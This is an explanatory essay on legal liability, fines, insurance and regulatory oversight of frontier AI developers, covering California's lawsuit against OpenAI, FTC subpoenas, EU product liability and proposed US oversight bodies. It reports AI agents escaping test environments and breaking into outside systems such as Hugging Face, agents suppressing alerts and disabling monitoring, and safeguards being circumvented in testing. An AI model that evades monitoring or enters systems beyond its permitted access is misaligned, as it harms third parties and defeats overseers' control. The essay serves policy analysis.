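Once investigators have connected an agent's action to a company, victims can sue for their losses, and a public authority can seek a fine or a court order. These penalties are valuable mainly because they deter harm: a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. That reason is stronger when the developer is more likely to be caught and is able to pay more.

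### When the threat of paying is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared two ways to make companies careful. The law can let a company choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm it causes, or it can require precautions in advance. Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better.

Two factors usually favour liability over regulation. A company tends to know more than a regulator about its own risks and what it would cost to reduce them, so it can choose better precautions if it has the right incentive. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after harm, while inspectors have to supervise careful companies too.

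The other two factors favour regulation. If a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, it has no financial reason to worry about the part it can't pay for. It may also escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.

Developers know their own models best, which favours liability over regulation. But the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns, and some of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 never noticed the intrusion, so they could not sue. Liability would also save little in administrative costs, since a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to supervise. Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is fully adequate in general, and that society often does best with both.

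### What a precaution is worth to the company

A simple formula shows how two of these factors weaken a company's incentive:

company's gain from a precaution = (fall in the probability of an accident) × (chance that victims trace and prove the harm) × (the smaller of the harm and the company's assets)

Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth $500 million to society (0.005 × $100 billion). If the company has $20 billion in assets and victims have a 40% chance of tracing the harm to it and proving their case, the precaution is worth only $40 million to the company (0.005 × 0.4 × $20 billion). These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the change in probability so precisely, but the precaution would be worth 12.5 times as much to society as to the company whatever the size of that change.

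| What the company can pay | Victims trace and prove 40% of cases | Victims trace and prove every case |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $40 million | $100 million |
| The full $100 billion | $200 million | $500 million |

If the precaution costs $200 million, society gains $300 million from it. Perfect tracing raises the precaution's value to the company from $40 million to $100 million, so the company still loses $100 million by taking it. Better records alone can't make up that loss. Someone has to require the precaution or find a way to make the company answerable for more than it owns.

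For smaller accidents, better tracing may be enough. If the harm is $1 billion, the same reduction in probability is worth $5 million to society but only $2 million to the company. With perfect tracing, it would be worth $5 million to both. The case for combining traceability with a binding rule is therefore strongest for catastrophes, and a legislature concerned mainly with ordinary accidents could rely much more on lawsuits.

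The formula leaves out customers who stop buying from a careless company and executives who don't want to hurt anyone. It also assumes that a regulator would pick the right precaution. A regulator that required a useless $200 million test would waste the money, and Shavell's point about knowledge gives some reason to expect such mistakes.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. An economist would make the same complaint about the $460 million that the company in the example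 leaves others to bear.

One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

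The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing puts so many organisations and people at risk that its benefits to society can't justify it. This claim suits harm spread across many victims, because the state can sue on behalf of everyone at risk before each victim discovers a break-in.

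Much of the case may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state argues that it was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has described the attack as a "warning shot" and said that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reported. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an attack can be foreseeable even if no one directed it.

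OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the state. The comparison with other laboratories would help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal, but a company can take normal precautions and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without working radios, even though few owners supplied them.

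These are still allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The number of incidents is also easy to misread, because the state's press release describes the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as at least 80 "cyber incidents", although the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). OpenAI had publicly reported 27.

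### Why the orders matter more than the penalty

California asks for up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unnamed defendants whom it may identify later. If a court found both entities liable and counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be:

$2,500 × 2 × 80 = $400,000

A court could instead count one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, for a maximum of $3.5 million, or one for each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, for a maximum of $85 million. Misleading statements can lead to far larger penalties, because a court may count each time the company made one. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at only $1,250 per violation.

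The state's request for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could affect OpenAI much more than the $400,000 penalty. A judge could prohibit tests of hacking ability until OpenAI had isolated the computers. If this delayed a product by one month, and the product was expected to earn $100 million a month, the delay would cost 250 times as much as the penalty. An injunction is also meant to prevent the next accident, so it can work even if the company couldn't pay for the harm. But the judge has to decide which precautions are good enough, and regulators have the same problem with broad principles.

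California also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This can remove the incentive to cut corners even when nobody can calculate the harm, because the penalty grows with the gain. But the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face earned OpenAI nothing directly, so the state would probably have to argue that lax testing brought OpenAI's products to market sooner or made them look safer to customers.

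The nuisance claim could also be expensive because a court can order a defendant to pay to remove the danger. In California's lead paint case, *People v. ConAgra*, a trial judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to clean up homes. After an appeal narrowed the order, the companies settled for $305 million. Cleanup after an agent attack is harder to define, but it might include paying affected organisations to search their systems and replace stolen passwords.

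KPBS reported that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would normally have to bring its own case to recover what it spent responding to the attack.

Private groups are also trying to use the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups make claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, asking for court orders but no money. Unlike a state attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so the groups may struggle to show that they are entitled to bring the case.

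### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission can reach companies in every state. Curi (2026) reported on 15 October, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

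Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC will allegedly send demands to other AI companies later. These demands could answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. They would also let investigators compare what different developers knew at a given time, which no victim could do alone.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But the agency's main consumer protection law generally doesn't let it fine a company for a first offence. The agency usually negotiates an order about future conduct and can then seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC's investigation could therefore lead to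 binding rules before Congress passes any, though only for two leading developers.

### How large the fines can be

The laws written specifically for frontier developers set their own maximum fines. The last column assumes a developer with yearly worldwide turnover of 20 billion dollars or euros.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large developers | $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover |
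| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $3 million, or 0.015% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million, or 3% of turnover |

The maximum European fine is 3% of turnover for any company with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. New York's legislature first set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it amended the act.

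A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids part of the problem with liability, because the authority can impose it before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a rule requires the $200 million precaution. Reputational damage aside, a company that skips it saves $200 million and risks $1 million per violation in California. The state would need to establish 200 violations to cancel out that saving. Under the AI Act, a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine would be enough, since a third of €600 million is €200 million.

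The European figure exaggerates the difference, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. American fines also bring publicity and possibly further lawsuits. Even so, a $1 million fine is more likely to make developers file their documents than to make them delay a valuable model.

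### Europe's new product liability rules

None of these fines compensates injured people. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive will make compensation easier to get when the product was put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

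In the hospital case described earlier, a missing unit led an application to draft too small a dose for a child. If the application was on sale after that date, the child's family could sue the software company as its manufacturer. They could also sue the adapter or the original developer if that company's model was a defective component. If several companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies must divide the cost among themselves. The clauses in which each company disclaimed responsibility to the next would not bind the family.

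The family would still need evidence, most of which the companies hold. If they can show that their claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In this case, the important evidence would be the exact message that the application sent to the model.

The directive also tells courts when to presume a defect, which leaves the manufacturer to prove otherwise:

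- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

For technically complex products, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving them and can show that they are likely. This matters for AI because even the developer may be unable to explain why its model produced a particular answer.

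The rules about evidence give a careful company more reason to keep good records, because it can use them to rebut a presumption. A careless company has mixed incentives, since a court can't order it to disclose a message it never stored, but a missing log may help convince the court that the family faces excessive difficulty in proving its case. The presumption about safety requirements will also be weaker until August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices. Before then, the family would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices in general.

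The directive leaves a serious gap for agent attacks because only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It mainly covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data that the claimant doesn't use exclusively for work. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. A company whose systems an agent damages must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law.

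Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. If a country is late, the family would be in a weaker position, because EU law generally doesn't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another. The family could still ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for its delay. An application released in 2025 could come under the new rules if it receives a major update in 2027 that counts as a substantial modification.

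### The CLAIM Act and its rivals

Victims of an AI agent's actions may have trouble bringing a case under existing US law. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI's staff did not intend to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the law has no settled way to attribute an agent's choices to the company that runs it.

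Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The National Law Review explains that developers would be liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. State liability law would continue to apply.

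This test would be fairly easy to apply to a break-in. A person who used stolen passwords to enter Hugging Face would have broken the law, so Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The test is harder to apply to conduct that is unlawful only if the person was careless or dishonest. If an agent gives a customer false information about a loan, a court would have to decide whether a person who said the same thing would have known it was false, and what it means for a model to know anything.

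The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would base liability on the company's own conduct. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill would also cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would give a careful developer a defence that the CLAIM Act draft may not offer. But Hugging Face would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, which is the hardest kind for a victim to get.

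The broadest proposal is Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Developers could face claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. Claims could cover financial losses as well as injuries. Courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so large developers would have more difficulty shifting the risk to their customers. A deployer that substantially modified a product would count as a developer.

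Developers would probably prefer the Hawley-Murphy standard of care in a civil suit, but they may find its criminal penalties more alarming than any damages. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. People can be imprisoned even if their company has too few assets to pay damages, which is one reason to use prison for the most serious recklessness.

### Can developers insure against this?

Critics of broad liability say no insurer would cover it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. The insurers had little past data to set prices, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. A small company that can't get insurance might leave the market, while a large one might keep operating and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

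If insurance were available, it could strengthen the incentive to be careful. In the $100 billion example, suppose the law required the company to buy $30 billion of insurance on top of its $20 billion in assets. With perfect tracing, the precaution would then be worth $250 million to the company and its insurer together (0.005 × $50 billion), which is more than its $200 million cost. But this works only if the insurer checks whether the company has taken the precaution and lowers the premium if it has. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive by reducing what a company loses when it is careless.

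The nuclear industry offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each American reactor operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any plant. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. This gives victims a reliable source of money and each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But because operators bear none of the cost beyond the limit, the arrangement depends on strict licensing and inspection, and a similar cap for AI developers without similar oversight would be a subsidy.

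In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never afford.

Suppose the precaution in the example also prevents minor escapes, which are 20 times as common as the catastrophe. The precaution would reduce the expected number of minor escapes by 0.1 (20 × 0.005). With perfect tracing, liability for the catastrophe gives the company $100 million of the $500 million incentive it should have. An award of $4 billion for each minor escape would supply the other $400 million.

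This works in theory, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards can lawfully reach ten times the victim's compensation. A $4 billion award for an escape that did $10 million of damage would be 400 times the damage. Weil's proposal could therefore narrow the gap in some cases, but it couldn't replace a rule that requires the precaution.

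### Judging decisions after the accident

Hindsight is a more general problem for any law that holds companies liable for carelessness. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge in winter to reduce the risk of a flood. Of those who judged the precaution in advance, 24% thought the city should take it. Of those told that the city had declined and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, although both groups had the same information about the risk.

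A jury that has seen a disaster may underestimate how reasonable a developer's decision looked beforehand. A memo written at the time of the release, with the estimate of the risk and the reasons for accepting it, partly corrects this by letting the jury consider more than the outcome. A memo saying that the staff expected trouble won't help the developer, but it shows that the danger was apparent without hindsight.

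Strict liability applies whether or not the company was careless, and the company still gains from precautions because it has fewer accidents to pay for. The EU directive is close to strict liability but allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries can remove that defence in some circumstances. In the hospital case, the developer had already documented that its model guesses missing facts, so the defence would be unlikely to protect it from a claim over those guesses.

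### Disclosure and safe harbours

Some evidence already supports the objection that liability discourages disclosure. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own public reports, including its October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such behaviour, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. The complaint may give the company reason to reconsider that policy.

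Experience in medicine suggests that openness about mistakes doesn't always attract lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) studied a programme at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Staff told patients about mistakes and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. The monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The programme also combined disclosure with compensation, which few AI developers have promised to do.

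Companies and some legislators propose safe harbours, which protect a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when used by professionals such as doctors or lawyers. The developer would first have to publish information about the model, including its known failures, and keep it up to date. The bill would not protect recklessness. It would reward disclosure, but in the hospital case it could shift more of the liability to the doctor, who had two minutes per prescription and had never seen the warning.

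A complete safe harbour also removes the incentive to do more than the conditions require. In the $100 billion example, ordinary liability gives the company a reason to spend up to $40 million on the precaution. If an audit certificate protected it from every claim, the company would have no financial reason to spend anything beyond the audit. Shavell argued in 1984 that compliance with a regulation should not by itself excuse a company from liability, because regulators never know enough to require every worthwhile precaution.

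Legal protection would reduce safety less if it covered a company's report of an accident but not the accident itself. Since the 1970s, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A law for AI developers could similarly stop plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence if it was filed promptly, but still let them prove the incident with logs and other records. The company would lose this protection if it reported late, left out important facts or ignored the same fault again.

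Such a law could also reduce fines for developers that report quickly and help their victims recover. This would give OpenAI a reason to disclose the next incident without rewarding carelessness. It would not help with incidents that a developer never detects, and a developer that expects to keep a break-in secret would still expect to avoid any fine by not reporting it.

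## What public oversight has to do

Lawsuits and fines mostly come after harm, and a developer that expects to keep an accident secret has little reason to fear either. Public oversight is supposed to find the danger before the harm occurs, so an authority must be able to see what a company is doing and make it change what it does.

### Five tasks

Suppose a developer's safety framework states that its monitoring program stops 98% of its agents' attempts to enter other people's computers. Someone has to obtain the test results and check whether the claim is true. If it is false, someone has to order a correction and impose a consequence if the company refuses. And if 98% turns out to be too low, someone has to raise the standard.

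| Task | What the company can do | What a private auditor can do | What only a public authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Keep records and publish them | Read whatever its contract or the law lets it see | Demand records from any developer, including one that has hired no auditor |
| Test claims | Run its own tests | Repeat the tests on the model it receives | Insist on testing a model that the company would prefer not to share |
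| Order corrections | Fix the fault when it chooses | Recommend a repair or refuse to sign | Require the repair by a certain date |
| Impose consequences | Discipline its staff | Resign, or withdraw a certificate | Fine the company or suspend the model |
| Revise the standard | Rewrite its own framework | Suggest improvements | Change the requirement for every developer |

A good private auditor may test the claim better than a government could. If the agents make 150 attempts a day and the auditor finds that the program stops only 90% of them, then 15 get through each day rather than three. But the auditor can't make the company act on that finding, and refusing to sign the report matters only if customers, investors or the law require a signature.

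A public authority can also revise the standard better, because it can collect reports from every company. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its models' first break-in in April 2026, an authority could have told the other developers to check their test environments months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor bound by confidentiality to one client couldn't have warned them.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

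A regulator with strong powers can often get what it wants by asking. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which settles most cases. If a company resists, the regulator moves up to a formal warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

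Ayres and Braithwaite thought it was a mistake to start with punishment, because that antagonises companies that meant to comply and teaches them to hide their problems. Persuasion is also much cheaper. But persuasion works on a company that cares only about money because the regulator can move on to sanctions if it fails.

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to hold back a model for a week and repeat a test. The model would earn $100 million a month, so the week costs about $23 million. If the regulator can only seek a fine of $1 million, a developer that considers only money will refuse. If the regulator can suspend the model for 45 days, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, refusing puts $150 million at risk. Even a 20% chance of suspension means an expected loss of $30 million, which is more than the delay would cost. The developer will probably agree, so the regulator won't have to suspend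 the model.

A severe sanction doesn't work well without smaller ones below it. If a regulator could only shut a company down, nobody would believe it would do so over a late report.

The same book describes "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the state can punish the company for breaking them. California's SB 53 comes close, but it does not require a regulator to approve the rules.

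The pyramid suits a regulator that deals with the same companies for years and has time to be patient, but it is a poor guide in an emergency. A regulator shouldn't spend a month reasoning with a developer whose agents are inside a hospital's network, so it needs the power to start near the top.

### Who would run it

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories mostly agreed that the US government should oversee them, but they disagreed about who should hold that power. The table compares four designs, one of which has no public supervisor.

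| Design | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Who reviews the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | The agency | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges developers a fee | The agency | Courts and Congress |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, working with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market | The federal government |
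| An industry-only body | Its member companies | Its member companies | Only the developer itself | Nobody outside the industry |
| Ball's licensed overseers | Competing private organisations | Presumably the developers that sign up | Nobody, but an overseer can withdraw a developer's legal protection | A government commission |

Amodei's aviation-style agency could carry out all five tasks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants it to have the power, from its first day, to block a release. Creating the agency would be difficult because Congress would have to pass a law, the agency would have to hire experts before it could judge a model, and the White House has shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. TechCentral reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency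 that approves medicines.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could start sooner. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become compulsory. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

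The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would supervise the new body too. The new body would then have its own overseer, but the SEC specializes in securities and would need people who understand AI models.

While participation is voluntary, Hassabis's proposed body would have less power over developers than FINRA has over brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A developer could leave Hassabis's body at any time until the tests became compulsory, and he doesn't set a date for that. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". It is also unclear how an American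 body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but worry about how it would be funded. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but money for deciding what counts as safe would have to come from neutral sources, and institutions that serve the public interest would do the testing. They would also tie each developer's funding to several years of guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

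A body run entirely by the industry would need no statute, so it could start work soonest. But without government oversight, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years. It could expel a careless member but could not stop that company from releasing models.

### Competing private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the most unusual design. A government commission would license several private organisations, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose one or none. The chosen organisation would audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

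Developers might all choose the most lenient overseer. Ball proposes to deter this with a collective penalty. If companies A and B both choose a lax overseer and B's model causes a disaster, the commission could revoke the overseer's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients.

The commission might hesitate to use this penalty, though, because it would punish A for B's mistake. There are also very few frontier developers. If six of them divided equally among three overseers, each overseer would have two clients and would lose half its clients by offending one. Competition among overseers works better in a market with hundreds of customers.

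The legal protection covers misuse by customers but not harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over the attack on Hugging Face. Ball argues that misuse is a poor subject for lawsuits, since nobody sues the electricity company when a criminal uses electricity. The comparison is weaker when the developer could have trained its model to refuse the criminal's request.

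### Powers that already exist

The European Commission has had the widest legal powers over frontier developers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can get access to the model, including its source code, and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a danger.

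The Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, this is a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. It can also fine one that supplies misleading information or refuses access. Before taking any of these steps, it can open a structured dialogue and make the developer's own promises binding. These powers look much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with dialogue at the bottom and recall at the top.

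These powers have gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an internal research model, so the Commission's authority over a similar case could be disputed.

American states rely more on private auditors. Illinois became the first to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including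 unredacted documents, but the developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out its safety framework. Complying with the law includes following that framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

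Under the Illinois law, a developer that promised little and kept its word would pass its audit, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The state receives the redacted report, so officials may not see the passage that worries the auditor most. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which don't yet exist for frontier models.

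From 2027, the act requires large developers to register with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of administering the law. This less noticed provision may be useful elsewhere because it makes developers pay for public supervision without letting them choose the supervisors.

California has regulated the auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Two laws of September 2026 divide the work:

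- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the reporter Ramos. State officials estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That version also let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct.
- SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an approved "independent verification organization", and how it can lose that status. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity among the grounds to consider.

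SB 813 was originally closer to Ball's plan. The March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it. This keeps the developer's incentive to take care but removes the main reward for volunteering for an audit. California's auditors may be well qualified but have few clients unless buyers, insurers or a later law require audits.

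Britain has the opposite combination, a skilled public tester with no legal power behind it. The government's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that its staff had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. Getting around the safeguards against biological misuse took experts ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, which is useful evidence that safeguards can improve. But a developer can decline to take part, and the institute can't stop a release.

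### A government that keeps the last word

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) tries to use private auditors without depending on them. Under its proposal, a private firm can check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government may decide whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. The Illinois law combines these two questions or leaves them out.

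Private firms would come in gradually:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited firm of the developer's choice both examine the developer.
3. Two accredited firms examine the developer. It chooses one and the government assigns the other, while the government still carries out some examinations itself.

The private firms would get a larger role only once a federal official certified that enough competent ones existed. Without that certification, the government would keep its existing role. If two examinations produced markedly different results, that would trigger a review. In the monitoring example, a firm that confirmed the 98% would have to explain why another firm had found 90%.

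ARI also wants the government to see how far developers have automated their own research. Every quarter, a developer would report figures such as the share of its computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of those systems' work that a human checks. It would have four business days to report a major change. Nobody could penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, so it would have less reason to hide bad news.

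In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The standards could become stricter but never weaker. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

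The government doesn't yet have the staff for the large amount of work the plan requires. ARI expects officials to run short of time before they run short of skill, and proposes special hiring and pay rules. Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved to private companies. If they are right, the plan is most likely to fail in its opening phase, when the government does everything.

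### Auditors and their clients

The Illinois law forbids a fee that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor and replace it. An auditor that expects to lose next year's contract over a bad report therefore has a reason to be lenient, even without a bonus for a good one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence on auditor independence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe their work with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit,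 and the factories they audited then polluted less.

ARI proposes several of the same measures. Developers would pay auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, the government would assign some of the auditors, and all auditors would rotate. No auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The Indian result supports this approach, though checking the work of auditors who test AI models would be harder. Anyone with the right instrument can measure pollution again and compare it with a numerical limit, but two honest auditors could test the same model for deception in different ways and disagree.

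### The Boeing 737 MAX

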